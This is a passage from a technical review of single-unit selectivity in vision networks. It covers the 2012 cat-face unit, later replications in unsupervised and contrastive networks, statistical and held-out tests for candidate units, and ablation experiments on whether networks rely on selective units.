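Dalal and colleagues used a larger and stricter version of this procedure. They looked for links between units and measurable properties, such as edges and texture, in small patches of agricultural photographs. They chose the units and descriptions using 70% of the images and tested them on the other 30%. Of 48,013 unit-property pairs, 22,332 were significant at the 5% level. They mention no correction for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce at most about 2,400 significant results, so it can't explain most of the 22,332.

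They also required a minimum effect size, and 13,164 pairs met both conditions. That minimum corresponds to an ROC area of about 0.67, roughly that of the best face unit in the untrained 2012 network. The held-out images came from the same datasets as the other images, so the test didn't measure whether the results hold for images from new sources. The team also used all the images, including the held-out ones, to set the boundaries between "low" and "high" values of each property, which leaked a little information from the held-out set.

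### Generated test images

Image generators can supply new pictures of almost any concept. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the 20 images that most activate a unit, group similar ones together and use a model that matches images with text to propose labels for each group. They then generate pictures from each label and measure what percentage activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary test photographs do. For one unit, the label "curly dense coat" scored 98%, while "small round beards", which might have sounded plausible, scored only 26%.

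The score is the fraction of generated pictures that activate the unit above a strict threshold, which only about 1% of the ordinary photographs exceed. A high score therefore can't come from a unit that responds to everything. But the score doesn't show how many of those photographs include a curly coat, or whether a generated picture of a smooth-coated dog would activate the unit just as strongly. The obvious remedy is to generate near-miss controls, such as smooth-coated dogs, with the same program and style of prompt.

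Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images are also biased towards labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all cats, generated pictures of tabby cats will activate it nearly every time, so "tabby cat" will seem as good a label as "cat".

Ji and colleagues report an average score of 86% for one network, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage comes from selection, because they discard labels that score below the initial average and then recalculate the average for the rest. Without this verification step, their method scores 73%. Removing bad labels is a legitimate use of a test, but the remaining labels need to be tested on a second batch of generated pictures to determine how much of the improvement is luck, and Ji and colleagues don't mention generating one.

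Generated pictures may also look unlike the images the network normally receives. When the team tested a network trained on satellite images, the average score fell to 75%, and the generated pictures clearly differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture.

### Significance tests for every pair

A researcher who searches many units for many concepts can also correct for the size of the search. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, did this for TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data rather than from images. They compared its 2,304 units with diagnostic codes in hospital records. For each concept $j$, they ranked the units by how much information their activations carried about it, and then calculated

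$$s_j=-\ln(\text{share of units that rank at least as high})\qquad\text{selectivity}=\frac{s_j}{s_1+\dots+s_C}$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts. A unit that stands out for one concept and no others has a selectivity near 1.

Knauer and Rodner calculated one p-value from the rank and another from the selectivity, then multiplied the smaller one by twice the number of unit-concept pairs. The most promising pair remained significant in two of four prediction tasks. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and they conclude that they did not find a grandmother cell.

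The correction is so strict that ranking first can never be significant, because some unit must rank first for every concept even if all the units are worthless. Knauer and Rodner recognise that significance effectively depends on selectivity alone. Their test also assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful for units in the same network and for related diagnoses.

A test like this can show that an association is unlikely to have arisen by chance during the search. It doesn't measure how often the unit would be wrong on new data, so it can't replace a held-out test.

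### A sequence of tests

A claim about a cat-face unit could go through the following steps.

1. Use a discovery set to search the units and choose the best one. Any number of units, labels and thresholds is acceptable here, but the resulting score is only a reason to continue.
2. Freeze the unit, the label and the threshold. Record which animals count as cats, how the images will be cropped, and which hit rate and false-alarm rate would count as success.
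3. Test the frozen unit on new images from the same source. About 1,000 cats and 6,000 distractors are enough for a fairly precise hit rate and for a useful limit on false alarms. A large drop at this step means that the discovery score was mostly luck.
4. Test it on images from several new sources, with the control groups included, and report each source separately. A large drop here means that the unit depended on something particular to the first source.
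5. Search a very large collection for counterexamples. Because the search picks out images for their high activation, they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.
6. Correct for the number of frozen units tested. A single unit needs no correction, however many units the discovery search covered. With 50 finalists, the 3 in the rule for false alarms becomes about 6.9, and ruling out a rate above 0.05% takes about 13,800 clean distractors instead of 6,000.

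If the unit fails the test and the researcher then adjusts the threshold or narrows the label to "cats facing the camera", the test images become part of the discovery set. The revised claim needs to be tested on new images.

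## Face and body units in later unsupervised networks

The main results in the 2012 report come from a single trained network, so testing its units on held-out images can't show whether other networks would develop similar ones. If the results are general, other networks trained without labels should also develop units for faces, bodies and cats, and some of those units should pass stricter tests. Later work provides good evidence of this for faces, less for bodies and very little for cats.

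### A near-copy of the 2012 network

*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) came closest to directly replicating the cat-face unit. The team wanted to train networks as large as Google's on a small cluster of graphics processors. As a demonstration, they rebuilt the 2012 design with about 1.8 billion parameters and searched the network for units that classified faces, upper bodies and cats.

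They changed several details. They trained on the central squares of 10 million YouTube thumbnails, the stills that represent videos on the site. They trained the three stages one after another instead of together, and used the same weights to filter an image and to reconstruct it. They also trained a network with 11 billion parameters on the same pictures. The table compares the accuracy of the best units, in per cent.

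| Network | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 2013 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Trained, 2012 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |
| Trained, 2013, 1.8 billion parameters | 88.2 | 80.2 | 73.0 |
| Trained, 2013, 11 billion parameters | 86.5 | 74.5 | 69.4 |

The team weighted the test images so that always answering "no" would score 64.7%, almost the same as in 2012. The face test again combined Labeled Faces in the Wild with ImageNet distractors. The team doesn't describe the body and cat images, so small differences from the 2012 results in those columns may come from the images used.

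A cat unit appeared again, but it was slightly weaker than the 2012 unit. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its accuracy of 73.0% implies a hit rate of 42%, compared with 47% for the 2012 unit. In the larger network, the implied hit rate falls to 32%, not far above the 27% for the best cat template in 2012. The team was surprised that the larger network had less selective units. The result shows that adding parameters to this design doesn't guarantee a better cat unit. It doesn't establish that size itself does harm, because the larger network also had larger filters in its upper stages, and the team suggests that networks of this size may need new algorithms.

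This replication is useful but not independent, because Andrew Ng was on both teams and Quoc Le helped to reproduce the original results. It also has the main weaknesses of the original test. The team used the same labelled images to choose each unit and to score it, and reports no tests with look-alikes such as dogs.

### Faces from random crops

Both of these networks learned from whole frames or central squares, and people tend to point cameras at faces, so a network might develop a face unit only because photographers had already centred the faces. Coates, Karpathy and Ng had tested this idea in 2012 with a simpler method, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They cut 57 million 32-by-32-pixel patches from 1.4 million YouTube thumbnails, at random places and scales. Most patches showed clutter or parts of things, and the team estimated that far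 fewer than 0.1% (57,000) contained a well-framed face.

They learned the units with K-means, the clustering method that served as a baseline in the other 2012 paper, but they applied it twice:

1. They divided each patch into 16 squares of 8 by 8 pixels and used K-means to learn 6,400 filters for such squares.
2. They grouped similar filters into 128 pools. Each pool outputs the highest response among its filters, so a patch produces 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers.
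3. They ran K-means again on these lists of numbers and learned 150,000 second-layer filters. The response of each filter is one unit.
4. They pooled similar second-layer filters in the same way, to obtain units that tolerate larger changes in position and size.

To find face units, every unit was tested on tens of thousands of faces and several hundred thousand other images, and scored by the area under its precision-recall curve.

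| Detector | PR area |
|---|---|
| Best second-layer unit | 86% |
| Best pooled second-layer unit | 80% |
| Linear classifier trained on labelled pixels | 77% |
| Best K-means filter on whole patches, from training data with extra faces | 64% |
| Best K-means filter on whole patches, from the full training data | About 45% |

The comparison with the supervised classifier is less dramatic than it sounds, because a linear classifier on pixels is a template, although one that labels helped to design. The result is best read as a tougher version of the template test by Le and colleagues. The face unit outperforms templates cut at random from the training images, and probably also the best template anyone could build. A supervised network with several layers would have been much harder to outperform.

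The last two rows suggest that the layers matter more than the exact learning rule. K-means on whole patches produced poor face detectors in both 2012 papers, but two rounds of K-means with pooling in between produced a good one. The team used 240 processor cores, while the Google network used 16,000.

Random cropping makes it unlikely that the units formed because of centred framing, though Coates and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that it rules this out. Framing could still have affected the test. The faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, some as randomly shifted and resized copies, and the other images presumably came from elsewhere, so differences between the collections could have raised the score. The team also chose the best of 150,000 units using the same labelled images that produced the published score, though with so many images, luck probably added little. They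 report results only for faces, which they considered the most common object in the thumbnails.

### Units for people in a network trained on sound

A network can also learn from the sound that accompanies a picture. Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Sight from Sound*, used 1.8 million video frames with no human labels for the images or sounds. They summarised the sound around each frame, sorted the summaries into 30 clusters and trained a network to predict the cluster from the frame alone.

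Online workers viewed the 60 frames that most activated each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to predict sound. For 91 units, at least 60% of the frames contained the same kind of object. Many of these units were selective for people, including babies and crowds. A network trained to track moving patches had 72 object units, but they more often responded to grass, water and other textures. Speech helps to predict a sound cluster, so representing people is useful for predicting sound.

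The evidence has the usual limits of top-activating images. People are common in home videos, which makes it easier for a unit to reach the 60% threshold. When Owens and colleagues used photographs from two other collections instead, only 67 units qualified, and units for babies made up a smaller share of them.

### Contrastive training

The strongest later evidence comes from networks trained with a contrastive objective, which rewards a network for giving similar outputs to two altered copies of one picture and different outputs to different pictures. The copies might differ in cropping or colour. The main network in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) is an AlexNet trained with a version of this objective called Barlow Twins.

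Barlow Twins passes two altered copies of every picture in a batch through the network. For each pair of outputs $i$ and $j$, it calculates $C_{ij}$, the correlation across the batch between output $i$ for the first copies and output $j$ for the second copies. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is small when each output gives matching values for the two copies, so the network learns to ignore changes in cropping and colour. The second term is small when different outputs are uncorrelated. Without it, every output could carry the same piece of information about a picture. Together the terms push the network to describe each picture in many different ways that survive the alterations. Barlow Twins doesn't directly push different pictures apart, but Prince and colleagues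 argue that it has much the same effect, and they found similar results with a second objective that does.

The formula contains no categories, but people did influence the training pictures. The network learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which people had collected by searching for particular things. The 2012 network learned from YouTube frames, which are less tidy, so its task was harder in this respect.

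### Choosing the units and testing them again

Prince and colleagues borrowed a brain-imaging procedure called a functional localizer, which uses a fixed set of pictures to find the parts of a brain that respond more strongly to one category than to others. Their set had 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. They counted a unit as face-selective if its average activation was significantly higher for faces than for each of the other groups. They chose body, scene and word units the same way and corrected for the number of units tested.

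In the first of the network's two hidden fully connected layers, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The average t-value for selective units was 13.4 in the trained layer and 6.6 in the untrained one. With 288 pictures per category, these t-values correspond to an index $d$ of roughly 1.1 and 0.55. The trained units' preference was therefore, on average, about as strong as that of the best cat-face unit of 2012, whose index was about 1.2, though the distractors were different.

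The team then showed the network 400 new colour pictures, 80 for each of five categories. The "object" group, which had contained only cars and guitars in the first set, was now more varied. The selected units still preferred their categories, while those in the untrained network did not. This test is better than the one in 2012 because the team changed both the pictures and their style after choosing the units, but it still tested preferences rather than detection.

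### What silencing the units did

Prince and colleagues also tested whether the selected units mattered for recognition. They first used labeled images to train a readout, a layer that predicts ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the network's last hidden layer, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The readout's top five predictions included the correct category 61.5% of the time. They then silenced all the network's face-selective units by setting their activations to zero, and repeated this for the other groups.

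| Units silenced | Categories that became hardest to recognise |
|---|---|
| Face units | Several dog breeds, and objects often shown with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
| Body units | Animals and clothing |
| Scene units | Some places and large objects |
| Word units | Insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. To avoid circular selection, the team used half of the test photographs to find the ten categories and the other half to measure the drop in accuracy. When they silenced equally large random groups of units, the drop did not differ much between categories.

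Across all 1,000 categories, those that activated a group of units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when the group was set to zero (average correlation −0.57). Part of this relationship is expected, because setting a unit to zero changes nothing for a picture that already leaves it at zero, so the largest changes must affect pictures that activate it. The size of the loss is more informative, because the readout could have relied on other units.

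The results are good evidence that the network's later layers and the readout use these groups. They are weaker evidence about faces, since ImageNet has no face category and the experiment couldn't measure how well the network recognised faces. The large effect on dog breeds also raises doubt about calling these "face" units. The units responded more strongly to human faces than to bodies, scenes, objects, written characters and scrambled pictures, but the localizer had no separate animal-face category, so some units may respond to any furry or forward-facing head.

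### Predicting responses in the brain

The same units helped to predict brain activity. Prince and colleagues used scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each point in a face-selective brain region, they predicted the response as a weighted sum of the activations of only the face-selective units. They allowed no negative weights and favoured sums with few units. They did the same for body, scene and word regions, and tested the predictions on 515 photographs not used in the fitting.

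Predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.58 in the main face region, 0.69 in a scene region, 0.48 in a body region and 0.28 in a word region. Correlations were much lower for units from an untrained network and for a network trained only to tell 3,372 people's faces apart, which reached 0.32 in the main face region. Learning to distinguish faces from everything else seems to match this region's responses better than learning to distinguish faces from one another, at least for varied photographs.

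The ban on negative weights matters because face and scene regions often respond in opposite ways, so a sum with negative weights can predict a face region from scene units. Without the restrictions, every group of units predicted every region reasonably well. A high correlation with a face region is therefore poor evidence that a unit is face-selective unless the method restricts how units can be combined. Even with the restrictions, the result concerns groups of units, not individual units, and a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

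### Forty kinds of test picture

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested face units with a much wider range of controls. They studied eight ResNet50 networks, each trained on ImageNet photographs with a different label-free objective, including Barlow Twins.

They used one set of pictures to choose units that responded more to faces than to objects or scenes. They then tested the units on two sets from earlier research, one in colour on white backgrounds and the other in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the final layer of all eight networks, the chosen units responded more, on average, to faces than to every other group, including bodies and written symbols. About 3.6% of the layer's units were face-selective. Units chosen in the same way from earlier layers, or from an untrained network, failed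 this second test.

The main experiment used 5,152 pictures in 40 conditions, many of which isolate a single property. The researchers showed the pictures to the networks and to 32 people in a brain scanner, then compared the networks' face units with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Across the 40 conditions, the average responses of the units and the region correlated at 0.73. Without the face pictures the correlation was still 0.59, so the non-face conditions that produced stronger responses in the units also tended, to some extent, to produce stronger responses in the region.

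The next table lists effects that the researchers found in the human face region, and whether the networks' face units showed them too.

| Effect in the human face region | Face units in the eight networks |
|---|---|
| Prefers round textures and objects to angular ones | Yes, in all eight |
| Prefers animals to large and small objects | Yes |
| Keeps this preference when distortion makes the pictures unrecognisable | Yes against large objects, weaker against small ones |
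| Prefers faces to objects at two picture sizes | Yes |
| Responds more to the category than to the size | In four networks |
| Prefers animal faces to objects | Yes |
| Prefers illusory faces to matched objects | Yes |
| Prefers cartoon faces to objects | In one network, with the reverse in four |
| Prefers eyes alone to objects | In four networks, with the reverse in three |

A "yes" can mean that only some of the eight networks showed the effect. Janini and Cichy tested each network separately, then calculated how likely they would be to get so many significant results if no network had the effect. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so even a few significant results out of eight are unlikely by chance. For the distorted animals and small objects, the published p-value of 0.0004 corresponds to significant results in only three networks by the formula they print, or four by the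 more usual one. Most of the other effects have p-values below 0.0001, which requires at least four networks by the printed formula or five by the usual one.

The units' failure to prefer cartoon faces to ordinary objects suggests that they don't detect the layout of a face alone, because the cartoons were black line drawings that kept the layout but removed skin, shading and fine texture. The units also respond to illusory faces, which shows that they don't need skin. They plausibly respond to a mixture of round shapes, shading and face-like parts, which is usually enough to pick out a photographed face. By the standard for drawings in the control sets above, "photographed faces" would be a safer label than "faces".

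The face units' preference for animal faces over objects makes it harder to justify calling them human-face detectors. The animals were cats, dogs, horses, pigs, rabbits, rodents, birds and fish. The human face region also prefers animal faces to objects, so the researchers counted this result as a success. But in a detector of human faces, every above-threshold response to a cat would be a false alarm. Janini and Cichy averaged over whole groups of units, so their results don't show how often any single unit would make this mistake.

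### Units that recur from one network to another

These studies all began with a category and looked for units that fit it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* first identifies units that behave alike in two separately trained networks, and only then examines what they respond to. The paper calls these units Rosetta neurons.

To find them, the researchers paired an image generator with a network that analyses images, such as DINOv2. They ran the same 50,000 images through both networks, using generated images because a generator's activations exist only while it is making an image. They then correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the other, position by position, and counted two units as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. As a check, they matched two image-analysing networks, once with real images and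 once with generated ones. The generated images produced about 93% as many matches as the real ones, and most of the matches were the same.

The number of matches grew with the size of the networks according to a power law:

$$\text{matched units}=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the average number of units in the two networks, $c$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, networks with ten times as many units would have about four times as many matches, so the matched share would fall by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 with extra constraints on its intermediate layers, was an exception among trained networks and showed no clear trend.

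The researchers explain the pattern as competition for units, because a network has more features to represent than units. The most useful features get their own units, which separately trained networks are likely to share, while less useful features are mixed together in ways that differ from network to network. If a feature's usefulness falls with its rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, the number of features with their own units grows as $x^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.4 to 2. On this account, a common and useful concept such as a face is more likely to get its own unit than a rare one, but the theory doesn't predict whether cats will get one.

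It also predicts that matched units become more selective as networks grow. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether a unit's top 20 pictures, with maps of where it was active, shared a single visual feature. In DINOv2, the image generators and OpenCLIP, a network trained on images with captions, the share of units judged to have one feature rose with network size among matched units and fell among the rest. Contrary to the prediction, the 11-billion-parameter network of 2013 had worse face, body and cat units than its smaller counterpart. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because it comes from a single pair of networks with an older design.

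To validate the judge, GPT-5.4, the researchers showed it a unit's top 20 pictures and then ten new ones: five activating pictures, which ranked just below the top 20, and five from the lower half of the unit's range. GPT-5.4 had to pick out the activating pictures. It classified 79% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It found 70% of the activating pictures, and 87% of its choices were correct. This shows it can extract useful information from the examples. But the task used the extremes of the range, where prediction is easiest, and didn't test the judgement the study relies on, which is whether a unit responds to one feature or several.

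That judgement also depends on how broadly one defines a feature. The researchers note that a unit that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals, but two if the categories are species. Their judge could also accept a texture or colour as a single feature. The study therefore supports the general idea that separately trained networks develop some of the same selective units, but it did not specifically test units for faces, bodies or cats. The matches are also not between two unsupervised networks, because category labels or text determine what the generators draw.

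### Bodies

The 2013 network has a second unit that classifies bodies well, and the contrastive network has units that kept their preference for bodies on new pictures. But Prince and colleagues found very few body units, and their second contrastive network had even fewer. They suspect that ImageNet shows too few poses and social situations. YouTube frames might show more of both, which would help explain why a network trained on them had a fairly good body unit.

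The body units may also respond to things that often appear with bodies, such as clothing. Silencing them made clothing hard to recognise, which would be expected whether they detect clothes or people. The localizer pictures couldn't separate these possibilities. Janini and Cichy included bodies without heads among their 40 conditions, but they selected only face and scene units. The next step is to test body units on hanging clothes, mannequins and seated people.

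### Cat faces

Apart from the 2013 copy, the most direct later evidence for a cat unit is weak. *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2016) describes a network trained on pairs of image regions from unlabelled video, and reports that one unit "fires on cats". As evidence, it shows only the pictures that most activated the unit, taken from a standard collection in which cats are one of the labelled categories.

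The newer work on faces gives some indirect reason to doubt that a unit found by searching for cats would be selective for them. Face units in self-supervised networks prefer animal faces to objects, and silencing these units impairs recognition of dog breeds, so a cat unit may well respond to dogs or people too. None of these studies started from cat pictures and looked for a unit that preferred them to other animals. This would be fairly easy to do with existing self-supervised networks, since Janini and Cichy's procedure would need only new pictures: cats to choose the units, then dogs, foxes and human faces to test them.

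One could also use the matching method to run the same pictures through the 2012 network and the 2013 copy and see whether their cat units respond to the same ones. Two units can be similarly accurate but detect different cats. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, these two would detect 47% and 42% of cats. If they had learned the same pattern, nearly 42% of cats would activate both units, but if their responses to cats were unrelated, only about 20% would, and "cat face" would be a poor description of what either had learned.

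## Removing the unit to see whether the network uses it

Finding cat units in many networks would show that they form reliably, but not that the networks use them. A unit may have almost no effect on later layers even if it is highly selective for cats, or a large effect even if it is only weakly selective.

Testing whether a network uses a unit requires an intervention, usually ablation, which means silencing the unit and measuring what the network then does worse. Other experiments change the image instead. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to erase a steam train from a scene, and the activation of a unit labelled "steam train" fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence of selectivity, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on the unit.

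### How to silence a unit

An ablation test of a cat unit has four steps:

1. Run the network on labelled images and record its error on cats and on other things.
2. Hold the unit's activation at one constant value for every image and run the network again.
3. Subtract the increase in error on other things from the increase in error on cats.
4. Repeat with random units from the same layer that have similar activity.

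Suppose silencing the unit raises the error by 6 percentage points on cat pictures and 1 point on other pictures, a difference of 5. If silencing random units gives differences between −1 and 1, the unit matters especially for cats. If it also gives about 5, cat pictures are probably easier to disrupt. The random units should be about as active as the tested unit, because silencing a rarely active unit changes little. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same principle to whole blocks of a vision network. It compares removing a block with making a change of the same size in the same place that is unrelated to what the block computed.

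The choice of constant also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero. But if later layers rarely receive zero from a unit, some of the damage comes from the unusual input rather than the missing information. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) warns of this kind of error in self-supervised networks.

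Setting the 2012 face unit to zero would be a poor way to remove it, because its activations tended to be above zero for faces and below zero for other images. Zero would put every image near the boundary between the two groups. The unit's average activation for images without a face would be a better substitute.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time in three kinds of image classifier and compared the rise in overall test error with each unit's mean selectivity. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to raise the error less. In an ImageNet network, silencing selective units raised the error no more than silencing others.

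Morcos et al. (2018) concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, and that highly selective units might even be harmful. They cited the 2012 cat-face and human-body units as examples of the kind of selectivity they were testing. They also cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result may not apply to a unit that detects, say, pointed ears.

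Part of the disagreement is about which units to compare. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out that selectivity differs greatly between layers. Late layers tend to have more selective units, but damage to early layers tends to do more harm, so pooling the layers can hide a positive relationship between selectivity and damage within each one. When they removed growing numbers of units from one layer at a time, removing selective units did more damage, at least in networks whose units output zero instead of negative values. This doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones.

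Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to judging a unit's importance by overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they silenced a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

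More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when silenced, lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will lose a few points by chance. But Zhou and colleagues also silenced random directions in the same layer and picked the worst class in the same way. Those drops were smaller, so picking the worst class can't explain the difference.

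They confirmed that selective units mattered little for overall accuracy, but found that a unit's selectivity did predict the size of the largest loss in any single class. It predicted less reliably which class that would be. A simple classifier that used each unit's overlap with labelled concepts correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38.7% of units in networks it had not been trained on. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but a unit's label is evidently an imperfect guide to how the network uses it.

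### Removing ski resorts and trees

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes a larger version of the test, in a VGG-16 network that also recognises places. The researchers ranked units by how much silencing each one lowered accuracy on a class in the training images, then measured the effect on separate images. The middle column gives balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, so chance is 50%.

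| Units silenced, out of 512 | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results were similar for the other classes. Silencing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average. This is strong evidence that the network relies on a small group of units for each class. But the researchers chose these units because silencing them did the most damage, so the experiment doesn't show that a unit chosen for its selectivity would matter as much.

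Their experiment on an image generator is closer to the test the cat unit would need. The generator had learned to produce pictures of churches without labels for the objects in them. The researchers chose the 20 units whose active regions best matched the trees in its pictures. Silencing these units reduced the total tree area in 10,000 pictures by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

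The researchers also switched on 20 door units. This added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. The units' effect therefore depends on the rest of the scene. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they help to produce objects rather than detect them.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show what happens when a trained network loses units, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units.

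In a network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, using a training penalty to lower average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was still about the same as in the ordinary network when selectivity was 0.12, and fell when selectivity went below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the strongest. The most selective weighted sums of units that a search could find had also become less selective, so the penalty hadn't merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations.

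Classifiers can therefore do well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. An ordinary classifier may still use its selective units, since a network trained under a penalty may learn a different solution. A few units could also be very selective even when the average is 0.22.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, offer a possible reason why selective units exist if the finished network hardly needs them. In an ImageNet classifier, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then fell in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start hurt final accuracy, but penalising it only from the fifth pass made little difference. In the finished network, silencing selective units did less damage than silencing random ones, except in the last group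 of layers. Some selective units may therefore be left over from an earlier stage of training. Nobody has checked whether this happens in networks like the 2012 network, which learned without class labels.

### When silencing a unit changes nothing

A null result is hard to interpret if several units carry the same information. Suppose that two units each output 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else, and that the next layer detects a cat when their sum is above 0.5. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing, because the sum is still 1 for every cat, but silencing both makes the network miss every cat. Ablating the units one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters.

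Real networks have this kind of redundancy, but the amount varies. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures it in models that answer questions about images. The researchers silenced groups of attention heads, which move information between parts of the input. In one model, 85.5% of the answers that changed when they silenced a group of 21 heads stayed the same when they silenced any one of those heads alone. In another model, the figure was 35.3%.

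Later parts of a network can also compensate when a unit is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses this effect, called self-repair, in language models. Some later units normally counteract an earlier unit's output, and silencing the earlier unit also stops them from doing so. The total effect of silencing it can then be small even if the unit was important.

The usual remedy is to silence more and more units, starting with the most selective, and compare the resulting curve with one for random units. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a photograph of a Birman cat. The researchers ranked channels by how strongly each one's reconstruction of the photograph concentrated on the cat's tail. After they silenced 70% of the channels, the network's probability for the correct class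 was 0.61 when they started with the tail channels and 0.83 when they chose channels at random. The tail channels evidently mattered more, but producing this difference required silencing most of the channels.

Redundancy is especially likely around the 2012 cat-face unit. It pools a 5-by-5 block of filters, and these blocks overlap, so two neighbouring units could share up to 20 of their 25 filters. A fair test would silence the unit both alone and together with all its neighbours.

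### When silencing a unit does damage

If silencing a unit makes the network worse at recognizing cats, the unit matters for cat pictures, but it may not be because the unit responds to cats. For example, silencing a unit that responds to both cats and sofas could hurt recognition of cats lying on sofas. Testing the network on cats without sofas and sofas without cats would show whether the loss comes from the unit's response to cats or to sofas.

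*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) shows two problems with silencing units in an image generator. Silencing 23 units associated with Van Gogh removed the style of his famous paintings, but those units also held information about unrelated concepts. Silencing all 14 units associated with dogs did not stop the generator from drawing dogs.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer result in a model that processes images, sound and text, adapted so that units with similar responses lay close together on a simulated sheet. Silencing the top 10% of face-selective units in its vision layers reduced face identification to nearly zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely the same. Silencing the units for those other categories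 left face identification almost intact.

The units in the model's face region had an average selectivity index of 0.36, compared with about 1.2 for the 2012 cat-face unit. The two figures come from different test images, but they suggest that a group of weakly selective units can be essential, although the result doesn't show that any single unit is.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found the opposite pattern, in which selective units had little effect on reconstruction. In a network trained without labels to reconstruct hidden parts of radar images, they identified 36 units that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise. Giving these units the activations they would have had on a clean image made reconstruction slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other units recovered 44.1% of the accuracy lost to the noise. The activations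 had to come from the same scene, since equally large changes based on a different scene made reconstruction worse.

### An ablation test for the 2012 units

Le and colleagues don't report removing the cat-face unit or the human-body unit. Their network has no class output, so a test couldn't measure classification accuracy and would have to measure something else, such as how well the network reconstructs cats. The reconstruction doesn't depend on the unit itself, so the researcher would need to silence the 25 filters that feed the unit's pool.

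Write $e=W_2f-x$ for the original reconstruction error and $S$ for the set of silenced filters. If $w_k$ is the column of $W_2$ that multiplies filter output $f_k$, then

$$\text{rise in squared error}=\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,e\cdot v\qquad\text{with}\quad v=\sum_{k\in S}f_k\,w_k$$

Here $v$ is the silenced filters' contribution to the reconstruction. If the original reconstruction was good, $e$ is small and the rise is close to $\lVert v\rVert^2$. Filters that respond strongly to cats usually contribute more to the reconstruction of cat images, so a larger rise on those images would add little to the evidence from the activations.

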